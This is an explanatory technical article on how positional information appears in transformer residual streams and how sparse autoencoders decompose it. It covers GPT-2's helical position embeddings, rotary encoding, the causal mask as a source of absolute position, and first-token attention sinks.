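# How sparse autoencoders decompose positional information in transformer activations

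## What are position signals, and what does a sparse autoencoder do with activations?

A position signal is the part of a language model's internal state that depends on where a word is in a text, regardless of which word it is. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, need this signal because their central operation, attention, doesn't account for word order by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the internal state of a trained model, hoping to split that state into interpretable parts. The SAE has to reconstruct the whole state, including the position signal, which is poorly suited to this method.

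### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, this vector has 768 entries.

Every layer of the model then adds to the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running total as the residual stream, and each token has its own. A layer consists of an attention block and a feedforward block, which both take the stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the vector in the stream at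 a given token and layer an activation, and an SAE takes these vectors as input.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a position signal that enters early stays there for all later layers unless some component cancels it. Only attention can carry information from one token to another, because the feedforward block handles each token separately. The residual stream is therefore the only channel between layers and between positions, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

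An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every token by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query at token i encodes what would be relevant there, and the key at token j encodes what that token has to offer. The head scores each pair by a dot product:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_h

where d_h is the number of entries in a query or key. A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and the result, after one more matrix, goes into the stream at token i. In models that generate text, a causal mask restricts the average to token i and the tokens before it, since a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it.

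The attention score does not depend on the position numbers i and j themselves. Without a mask, reordering the input tokens therefore reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where X is the list of token vectors and P is any reordering of it.

The causal mask weakens this symmetry, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out. In a model with no position encoding, first-layer attention at the full stop averages the same tokens with the same scores in "the dog chased the cat." and "the cat chased the dog.", so its output is identical. A difference can arise in the second layer, because the mask has let "cat" receive information from "dog" in the first text but not in the second. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) relates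 this asymmetry to researchers' success in training causal transformers without position encoding. The mask alone is still a poor measure of distance, and most designers supply position explicitly.

### Two ways to encode position

GPT-2 has a learned position embedding, which Yedidia (2023) describes in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* as a table with 1,024 rows of 768 entries, one row for each position in the longest text the model accepts. The model adds the row for a token's position to the token's embedding before the first layer. The word "bank" in position 7 therefore starts out as the vector for "bank" plus row 7 of the table.

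Li notes that multiplication by the query matrix distributes over the sum, so every query in the first layer contains one term from the token and another from the position. The same holds for keys and values. The model has no trained vector for any position beyond the table's last row. The design doesn't require neighbouring rows to be similar, but training made them so in GPT-2, where Yedidia found that the rows trace a helix. The first transformers, from 2017, used fixed sine and cosine values instead of a learned table, although their designers had tried both and found them about equally good, as *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) recounts.

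Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, acts inside each attention head and leaves the input embeddings unchanged. The model rotates the query and the key by angles proportional to their tokens' positions before taking the dot product, so the effect on the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Su and colleagues contrast this multiplicative method with earlier additive ones. The values usually stay unrotated, so position affects how much weight a head gives to each token but does not enter the content that the head passes on.

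In a rotary model, "bank" has the same input vector in position 7 and in position 700. If the residual stream contains a position signal in some later layer, the model's layers must have produced it. In GPT-2, the signal comes from a table that anyone can inspect.

Researchers have trained SAEs on models of both designs. Li's survey lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models with learned embeddings and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families among those with rotary encoding, which *When Attention Goes Blind* calls the current default. Some of the newest models use less rotary encoding or none. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift in models that alternate between layers with attention over the whole text and layers with a more local or recurrent operation. In the whole-text layers, designers went from full rotary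 encoding to a partial version and most recently to none. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, has no rotary encoding in any layer. It is the first such frontier model that Raschka (2026) is aware of, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

The position signal in all these models can be measured with the positional mean, which is the average activation at one position over many texts, minus the average over all positions. At GPT-2's input, if the mix of words is about the same at every position, the tokens' contribution cancels and leaves that position's row of the position-embedding table minus the average row. Later layers and rotary models have no such table to compare with, but the positional mean is calculated the same way. The positional means form a path as position increases, called the positional curve.

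Principal component analysis (PCA) and cosine similarity are standard tools for describing such a curve. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered by the amount of variation. The first two or three directions often give a usable picture of vectors with hundreds of entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

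### The sparse autoencoder

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these directions.

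In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation from the language model and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector f has one entry for each latent, or item in the SAE's dictionary. The function σ keeps these entries from going below zero, and the two b's are constant offsets. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has entries. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines an SAE for GPT-2 with 24,576 latents for activations with 768 entries, or 32 latents per entry.

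With so many latents, exact reconstruction would be easy and would explain nothing. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as the SAE uses its latents more, and λ sets the balance between low error and a sparse code.

There are several ways to measure how much an SAE uses its latents. L0 counts the nonzero latents, and L1 adds up their values. If an SAE rebuilds an activation from two latents with values 3 and 1, L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. With four latents at 1 each, L0 rises to 4 and L1 stays the same. L0 is closer to what most people mean by sparse, but it changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a gradient. Bricken and colleagues used L1, which has one. L1 depends on the size of the values as well as the number of nonzero latents, so it only works as a penalty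 if the decoder's vectors have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every value in f and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Other designs build sparsity into σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so every token has the same number of active latents and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and analysed published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that uses rotary position embeddings.

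In this field, "activation" can refer to the language model's activation, which is a vector x, or to a latent's activation, which is a number, its entry in f, that changes with every token. Each latent also has a decoder direction, the matching column of W_dec, which is a vector that stays fixed after training. When a latent fires, meaning its activation is above zero, the decoder adds this direction to the reconstruction, scaled by the activation.

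A latent's activation shows when the latent is in use, for instance at positions 40 to 60, while its decoder direction gives the direction of its contribution in the model's activation space. People mostly label latents by the texts on which they fire. Two latents that never fire on the same token can have almost the same decoder direction, and a list of those texts would not reveal it.

### Where position departs from the assumption

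An SAE rests on an assumption about the activations. Bricken and colleagues state it as an approximation:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction, f_i is its strength on the current token, and only a few of the strengths are nonzero. Without this sparsity, it is impossible in general to recover 24,576 unknown strengths from 768 numbers, because infinitely many combinations fit. If only a few strengths are above zero, the problem can have a unique answer, which engineers use in compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues also thought sparsity was plausible in itself, since most things that a text might be about are absent from most texts. For example, a latent for Korean can stay at zero on nearly every English token.

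Sun and colleagues observe that position is always relevant to a model's predictions, since the model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop. They suggest that the model may therefore store position in a consistent direction on every token. A sparse autoencoder would naturally represent such a direction with a dense latent, which they define as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. But a latent that is always on incurs the L1 penalty on every token, or takes up one of the k places in every TopK code.

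Position also varies continuously, with no natural boundary between position 400 and position 401. Trained models represent it along a curve, which no single direction can fully capture. If the curve were a straight line, one direction could carry the whole signal, with a strength that rose steadily through the text. Yedidia remarks that a human engineer might design it this way, reserving one of the 768 entries for a plain count. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for many other quantities, including ages, temperatures and colours, in a Llama model with rotary encoding. They argue that SAEs in their usual form are built on the assumption that each concept is a single direction scaled up or down.

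The two difficulties can occur separately. Temperature is continuous, but few texts mention it. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe track the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is always present but may need only one axis. Position is always present and follows a curved path, so if SAEs handle it badly, either property could be the cause.

In GPT-2, Chughtai and Lau found about 50 latents devoted to position, most of which fire on a limited stretch of the text, whatever the token. These position-range latents might faithfully describe how the model represents position. Each has a clear and accurate label, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the shape of the activations somewhere in its code. But the description might be wasteful, because 50 latents are a lot for a curve that lies mostly in three dimensions.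 It might also mislead readers into believing that the model has a separate detector for each stretch of text, when it has one continuous curve. Chughtai and Lau themselves warned that their accurate explanations "lose sight of" the geometry.

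## What shape do learned position signals take?

Yedidia ran a principal component analysis on the 1,024 rows of GPT-2 small's position-embedding table and found that three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Plotted along those directions, the rows form a helix, the geometry that Chughtai and Lau had in mind, with the early positions at one end and the late positions at the other.

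A helix combines a rotation with a steady drift. An idealised one places position t at

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

where r is the radius, ω is the angle per position and c is the drift per position. The first two coordinates repeat after every full turn, so on their own they would give positions one turn apart the same point. The drift keeps those positions separate. The dot product of positions i and j contains the term r² cos ω(i − j), which rises and falls as the distance between them grows. Researchers noticed this oscillation before anyone described the helix. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, reported a periodic pattern in the cosine similarities between GPT-2's rows, and Yedidia pointed out in 2023 that a helix accounts for patterns of this kind.

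### Where the helix breaks down

Position 0 is so far from the other points that Yedidia left it out of the plots. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) gives a likely reason. The first token in GPT-2 is an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention whatever its content. Every query in GPT-2 includes a constant vector, the query bias. In layers 4 to 11, the positional part of the key at the first position points strongly along this bias, while the keys at all other positions tend to point away from it. Queries from anywhere in the text therefore favour the first token by default. If position 0 were next to position 1 on the curve, their keys would be similar and position 1 would probably attract much of the same attention.

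The last position, 1023, is also an outlier, and Yedidia had no explanation for it. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a much smaller model that also has a helix, with the last row close to the origin. The post's guess is that this row matters less than the others because no token comes after it.

The first 100 or so positions also lie partly outside the three-dimensional subspace. In OpenAI's models, the helix looks frayed at the early end. When Yedidia removed those positions and repeated the analysis, the fraying disappeared and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. Yedidia also analyzed the first 100 positions alone and found them spread widely apart, so these models seem to distinguish early positions more sharply than late ones.

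Yedidia plotted the position embeddings of nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. Eight formed a clear helix, while those of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, only loosely resembled one. The Stanford helices had more loops and rougher curves than OpenAI's, and three dimensions held less of their variance. The two groups used different training data, but Yedidia didn't know whether that caused the differences.

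### Other models with learned embeddings

In many other models, the learned position embeddings don't have the same shape as GPT-2's. Wang and Chen compared GPT-2 with BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. They trained a linear regression to predict the position number from its embedding, using only GPT-2's first 512 positions to match the other two models. They also trained a classifier to tell which of two positions comes first.

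| Position embedding | Average error in position | Errors in ordering two positions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 0.0 | 5.08% |

In BERT, position embeddings are similar for nearby positions, but Wang and Chen saw no pattern at longer distances. They also found a visible break at position 128, which arose because BERT's developers trained it on texts of 128 tokens before moving to 512. Covering the same share of the total variation takes far more dimensions for BERT's embeddings than for GPT-2's. Wang and Chen suggest that exact positions are of little use to a model with context on both sides, because it can usually predict a missing word from its neighbours.

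However, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, found that some models trained to predict masked words learn something close to the sine and cosine encoding on their own. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that RoBERTa is one of them. It also found two positional biases in GPT-2's attention, one wave-like and one that changes linearly with distance. A helix could produce the wave-like bias through its rotation and the linear one through its drift.

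*Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) is the largest comparison of learned position signals in models that predict the next token. Luo and Love plotted cosine similarity against distance and found strong oscillations in every size of GPT-2. Of five OPT models, which were trained on general text, only the one with 350 million parameters resembled GPT-2. In the Galactica family, trained on academic papers, the smaller models had periodic patterns, but similarity in the largest was closer to a plain decline. Among models with GPT-2's architecture but different training data, one trained on Python code had its own oscillations. In others, trained on neuroscience articles, similarity fell weakly over about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and returned to zero. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce GPT-2's helix.

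Nearly all these models give similar vectors to neighbouring positions. *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (Halvdansson, 2025) found the same in an 89-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, although the model's embeddings varied less regularly than fixed sine waves. A helix can also occur without learned embeddings. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) found helical paths in both the encoder and decoder of a transformer with a fixed sine and cosine encoding. Lu and Guo submitted their paper in June 2023, a month before Yedidia's post.

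### Separating position from content at any layer

To follow position through the later layers, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here h(c, t) is the activation at position t of text c in a chosen layer. The calculation needs many texts of equal length and goes as follows:

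1. Average all the activations, over every text and position. This gives μ.
2. Average the activations at position t over all texts and subtract μ. This gives pos(t), the positional mean.
3. Average the activations in text c over all positions and subtract μ. This gives ctx(c), which reflects what the text is about.
4. Subtract all three from h(c, t). The remainder is resid(c, t), which contains whatever is particular to this token in this place.

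For example, suppose one coordinate has the values 5 and 9 at positions 1 and 2 of text A, and 1 and 3 at the same positions of text B. The overall average μ is 4.5. The averages at the two positions are 3 and 6, so the positional means are −1.5 and +1.5. The averages of the two texts are 7 and 2, so the context parts are +2.5 and −2.5. For text A at position 1, the first three parts add up to 4.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the residual is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5.

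Averaging isolates position because the context parts sum to zero over all texts, and so do the residuals at any one position. This cancellation holds by construction in every layer of every model, including rotary models such as Llama 2, which Song and Zhong also analysed. It therefore can't show that the model itself treats position as a separate quantity. The positional mean also includes anything else that varies with position on average. If texts in the sample tend to start with a capital letter, pos(0) will partly reflect capital letters.

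Song and Zhong found that the positional signal in GPT-2 is large, low-dimensional and nearly separate from content. They estimate the rank of the positional means, or the number of dimensions they occupy, at about 11 to 12 out of 768. Yedidia's three dimensions are compatible with this estimate, since they cover about 90% of the variance at the input and the rank also counts weaker dimensions that stand out from noise. The relative norm, which compares the size of the positional part with that of the activations after subtracting μ, is 0.76 to 0.84, so a sparse autoencoder that left out position would have a large reconstruction error. The overlap between positional and context vectors is only about 0.04 to 0.05, which means they are nearly perpendicular.

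The learned signal is also smoother than the fixed sines and cosines that the first transformers used to encode position. Song and Zhong compared the two through their Gram matrices, which list the dot product of every pair of position vectors. The matrix for the fixed encoding has sharp spikes on the diagonal, where each position is paired with itself, while the matrix for the learned signal changes gradually there. The learned signal also occupies fewer dimensions and consists more of low-frequency waves.

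### Why smooth similarity needs few dimensions

Song and Zhong proved a theorem that connects these properties. Each entry G(i, j) of the Gram matrix G is the dot product of pos(i) and pos(j). G is smooth if its entries change gradually from one position to the next. Any row of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a row that changes gradually contains very little of the high-frequency waves. A smooth G is therefore close to a matrix built only from the k lowest-frequency waves, for some small k.

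A matrix built from k waves has rank at most k. The rank of a Gram matrix equals the number of dimensions its vectors span, so the positional means must lie close to a k-dimensional subspace, and their coordinates there are combinations of slow waves. The theorem bounds the error of this approximation. The bound shrinks as k grows, and faster when G is smoother.

The theorem assumes smoothness and doesn't explain why training produces it. Song and Zhong found that the positional signal was not smooth in transformers trained on addition problems. This is plausible because adjacent positions in a sum can have different roles, such as the last digit of a number and a plus sign, whereas positions 400 and 401 in ordinary prose have much the same role.

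Later work derived exact curves under a stronger condition. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words for times and places, such as months and years. They assume that how often two such words occur together depends only on the distance between them. For concepts that wrap around, like the months, they prove that each principal component of the word embeddings is then a sine or cosine wave. For historical years, which have a beginning and an end, they also assume that the association decays exponentially with distance. The components are again waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The size of component n is

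a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where k_n is the frequency of the wave and σ is the distance over which the association fades. Slow waves have larger amplitudes, so a plot of the top two components gives a circle or an open loop, and faster ripples appear when a third is added. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including the spherical arrangement of stars and planets in large language models.

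The wave mathematics in this theory applies to token positions, although the part about text statistics does not, because positions are not words. The mathematics resolves an apparent contradiction in Wang and Chen's results, where a linear regression could recover positions from a curve. Karkada and colleagues show that a weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight ramp, and that adding faster waves improves the fit. Accurate linear decoding is therefore not evidence that a model represents a quantity along a straight line.

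### Why the curve bends

A straight line works badly as the shape of a position signal, even though it is as smooth and low-dimensional as a curve can be. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues explain why in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025). They study how a Claude model counts the characters in a line of text, but their argument applies to any long scale of numbers.

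If positions lie on a straight line, neighbours need some minimum spacing δ so that the model can tell them apart despite noise. With 1,024 positions, the two ends are then 1,023δ apart, so some of the vectors must be very long. Shortening the line makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Normalisation makes this worse, because GPT-2 rescales every activation to a standard size before each attention block, which removes most differences in length. After rescaling, a straight line covers an angle of at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, or less than 0.2 degrees per step if 1,024 positions are spread evenly.

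Vectors of unequal length would also disturb the representation of words. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, observes that rescaling divides a token's embedding by the length of the token and position vectors combined. GPT-2's token embeddings are almost perpendicular to its position embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so this combined length is close to

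√(|token|² + |position|²)

If the length of the position vector varied a lot, the strength of a word's signal would depend on where the word appeared. Gibson found that the lengths of GPT-2's position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Vectors of constant length lie on a sphere, and a path that stays on a sphere has to curve.

At the opposite extreme, each position could have its own dimension. All positions would be equally easy to tell apart, but GPT-2 small would need 1,024 dimensions and has only 768, which must also represent all its other information. Gurnee and colleagues add that such a code would be fragile if the model's estimate of the quantity was slightly off. They conclude that models compromise by using a curve in a few dimensions, bent enough to keep distant values apart.

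Gurnee and colleagues' main example of this compromise uses points evenly spaced around a circle. They choose an ideal pattern of similarity, in which each point's vector is similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all others. The similarity matrix therefore has a band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vectors with exactly these similarities exist when there are as many dimensions as points. They then keep only the top five eigenvectors of the matrix, which gives the closest five-dimensional approximation by squared error. The new matrix has a wider band, with fainter stripes of negative and positive similarity on both sides. They call this pattern ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing.

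The stripes come from the missing fast waves. Because similarity on the circle depends only on distance, the eigenvectors are again waves. The top five are a constant, a sine and cosine that go around once, and a sine and cosine that go around twice. If the original band is very narrow, all five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is about

s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

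The similarity between two points is 1 when they are identical and falls to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to 0 at 144 degrees and rises to +0.2 on the far side of the circle. A narrow peak with flat surroundings would need many fast waves to cancel these swings, more than five dimensions can represent. In a three-dimensional plot, the same effect appears as ripples in the curve.

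Gurnee and colleagues also obtained ripples without Fourier analysis. They simulated 100 particles on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, again arranged in a ring. Each particle attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The particles settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities had two rings around the central band. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, it resembled the seam of a baseball.

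A curve made of waves also lets one matrix move every point k steps along the circle, because this move rotates each sine and cosine pair by a fixed angle. The simulated curves generally lack this advantage. On a helix, the same move is a rotation plus a shift along the axis. An attention head could use such a matrix to compare each token with the one k places earlier, wherever the pair occurs in the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that along a single straight axis, a head's comparison amounts to multiplying the two values, and the product keeps growing without peaking at any particular distance.

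Gurnee and colleagues cite GPT-2's embeddings as one of the earliest observations of ringing, and their argument offers an answer to why the curve is a helix, a question Yedidia left open in 2023. However, the argument assumes a pattern of similarity rather than deriving it from GPT-2's training. Luo and Love, who published a few months earlier, found the oscillations puzzling and suspected they might be an artefact of training. Their comparison of GPT-2 with OPT is still a problem for the argument from limited space. The smallest OPT model is about the size of GPT-2 small, so limited space should affect it just as much, but its position embeddings lack GPT-2's periodic pattern.

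## How does position get into the residual stream of a rotary model?

Unlike GPT-2, a rotary model has no position table, but its residual stream acquires a position signal within a few layers. The causal mask and the first token of the text appear to be important sources of this signal.

### The rotary formula

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, the model rotates pair m by the angle i·g_m, where

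g_m = 10000^(−2(m−1)/d)

and d is the number of entries in the query. The first pair turns by one radian per token, or about 57 degrees, and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, note, some newer models such as Llama 3 replace 10,000 with 500,000, which slows down every pair except the first.

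Take a single pair with rotation speed g. Before the rotation, the query has length |q| and angle α, and the key has length |k| and angle β. Afterwards their angles are α + i·g and β + j·g. A dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so this pair adds

|q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)g)

to the score. The positions i and j only appear as a difference. The same holds for the sum over all pairs. If R is the matrix that rotates every pair by one step, then

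(R^i q_i) · (R^j k_j) = q_i · R^(j−i) k_j

A query at position 7 and a key at position 5 therefore give the same score as they would at positions 707 and 705.

A head can use this to attend to a fixed distance. If every key is the same vector k and every query is k turned back by one step, the score is highest for the token one place earlier, anywhere in the text. Barbero and colleagues found a head with this pattern in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head relies on relative position but doesn't record absolute position, since it does the same thing at position 7 as at position 707.

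However, the formula takes q_i and k_j as given, and the model calculates both from the residual stream. If the stream at position 707 differs systematically from the stream at position 7, the queries and keys differ too, and the scores depend on absolute position. The token embeddings contain no such difference, so it has to come from the output of attention.

### How the causal mask brings position back

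Counting positions from 0, the softmax weight that token i gives to token j under a causal mask is

a(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i0) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii)]

The softmax denominator has i + 1 terms, one for each token up to and including token i, so it depends on i even if every score depends only on the offset i − j. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, add that this effect can fade. If a head gives distant tokens ever smaller weights, the denominator may approach a limit, and later positions become hard to tell apart.

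As a hypothetical example, suppose a head gives the first token weight c and every other token weight 1 before normalization. Token i can attend to the first token and i others, so its attention to the first token is c / (c + i).

| Position i | Attention to first token, c = 1 | Attention to first token, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The head's average output at position i is a·v₀ + (1 − a)·v̄, where a is the attention on the first token, v₀ is the first token's value vector, and v̄ is the average value vector of the other tokens. As i increases, the output moves from v₀ towards v̄ along a straight line.

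Two such heads that write in different directions trace a curve. With c = 1 and c = 50, position i has the coordinates (1/(1 + i), 50/(50 + i)). The first coordinate loses most of its value between positions 1 and 10, while the second changes little. Between positions 10 and 100, the second coordinate changes more than the first, so the curve bends. Early positions are also farther apart on the curve than late ones. The step from position 0 to position 1 changes the first coordinate by 0.5, while the step from 1,000 to 1,001 changes each coordinate by less than 0.0001.

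None of this works if v₀ equals v̄. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that under uniform attention, if the average value vector is the same at every position, so is the average output. Many models avoid this problem by starting every text with the same special token, which gives v₀ a fixed value of its own.

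Unequal attention can also create a difference without a marker. If a head gives more weight to tokens with a high value in some coordinate, its average output rises over the first positions and then levels off. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, while each later token can attend to one more token than the last. Similarly, the highest of several dice rolls tends to increase with the number of dice. Dong and colleagues simulated 10,000 random sequences of 2,048 tokens and found this pattern both with rotary encoding and without any position encoding.

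The example also leaves out the rotation, which can add positional information to the stream in another way. The first token is at position 0, so a later token's offset from it equals that token's absolute position. If a head responds strongly to the first token, the rotary formula can also make its weight c vary with distance. In principle, several such heads could write waves similar to those in GPT-2's table into the stream.

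The mask alone is a limited substitute for a position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested whether models could learn a bias towards certain positions when the training data contained one. It reports that models with rotary encoding or fixed sine waves learned such a bias at both ends of the sequence. Models with only a causal mask learned it at the beginning, where the example's curve also separates positions best.

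*Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the mask can produce position-dependent attention patterns even in a network without parameters, and that these patterns tend to favour nearby tokens. One plausible reason is that attention at neighbouring positions averages over nearly the same preceding tokens, which makes the activations there similar.

### Absolute position in attention

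Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect of absolute position on attention in three families of rotary models: Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B. They used 64 extracts from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, and sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens for each head. They then fitted two regressions to the scores. The first has a separate free parameter for every offset, so it captures any pattern that depends on relative position alone. The second also includes i and j. The leakage of absolute position is

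ΔR² = R²(offset, i and j) − R²(offset only)

where R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a regression accounts for.

Absolute position accounts for up to 5% of the variation in a single head in Llama 3.2 1B, 11% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 24% in Mistral 7B, beyond what the offset explains. Most heads are far below these peaks, and the averages over all heads are between 1% and 2%. In Llama, the average was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the leakage doesn't depend on content.

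Most of the leakage occurs in the first 25 tokens, as the averages by query position show:

| Query position | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Ruscio and colleagues estimated the causal mask's contribution by removing the mask and attributing the remaining leakage to the residual stream. By this estimate, the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage for the first five positions in Qwen, 62% in Llama 3.2 3B and 49% in Mistral.

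These shares are rough. When averaged over all positions and heads, Mistral's leakage without the mask fell to 12% of its original value, which would make the mask's share 88%. Averaging the ratios for each layer instead gives a share of only 34%. The models were also trained with the mask, so removing it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for.

It is also unclear what the regressions measured. Ruscio and colleagues define ΔR² on the scores before softmax. The mask can't affect these scores in the first layer, where they are computed directly from the token embeddings. Yet removing the mask roughly halved the leakage in Mistral's first layer, which suggests that the measured quantity includes the softmax. In either case, ΔR² describes attention and can't show the shape of the position signal in the residual stream.

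### The role of the first token

Ruscio and colleagues trace part of the residual stream's contribution back to the first token. Under a causal mask, this token can only attend to itself, so its activation in every layer depends only on the token's identity. Llama and Mistral start every text with the same beginning-of-sequence marker. In every layer they checked, the activation at position 0 was identical across eight texts. In the middle layers, its norm was also about 14 times that of typical activations later in the text. This matches the fixed v₀ in the example, and many heads give the marker a large weight. Qwen has no such marker, so its first activation varies with the text.

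An older Llama model can distinguish the first position even without a special token. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) gave LLaMA-7B each token in its vocabulary as a one-token text. The vast majority produced unusually long activation vectors. The researchers suspect that the model has learned a way to detect the first position, since rotary encoding doesn't directly identify it.

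Ruscio and colleagues tested the marker's influence on later tokens by replacing its embedding in Llama 3.2 3B with a random token's. With the mask removed, leakage in the first five positions fell from 0.115 to 0.068, a drop of 40%. They did not identify the source of the remaining 60%. The test is indirect, because without the mask the first token can attend to the whole text and its activation is no longer fixed.

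When the researchers made a more drastic change, replacing the first token's activation in every layer with an average from the middle of the same text, leakage rose by 28% instead of falling. They attribute the rise to the replacement varying from text to text, unlike the original activation.

They also tried to remove the position signal from Llama 3.2 1B by deleting the one direction in the residual stream that best predicts position, but this lowered the leakage by only 3%. That result is consistent with a curve through several dimensions, but also with any other signal spread over many directions.

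Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the residual stream. They averaged activations at each position over about 32,000 texts, using variants of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages were spread evenly over all positions. They found the same first-layer pattern in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Yi 9B, which all use rotary encoding.

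The positional signal is easiest to trace when each token can attend only to the previous 512 tokens. With this restriction, the number of distinct positions grew by about 512 per layer, as expected if the signal starts with the first tokens and each layer can carry it one window further.

The researchers then removed the positional mean of the first four tokens from the values that attention reads. In the rotary TinyLlama, this left the average activations after position 256 with a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to the originals. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6 to over 1,000. Removing the positional means of tokens 4 to 256 instead left a similarity of 0.99 and hardly affected perplexity. Removing the content of the first four tokens, but not their position, also had little effect.

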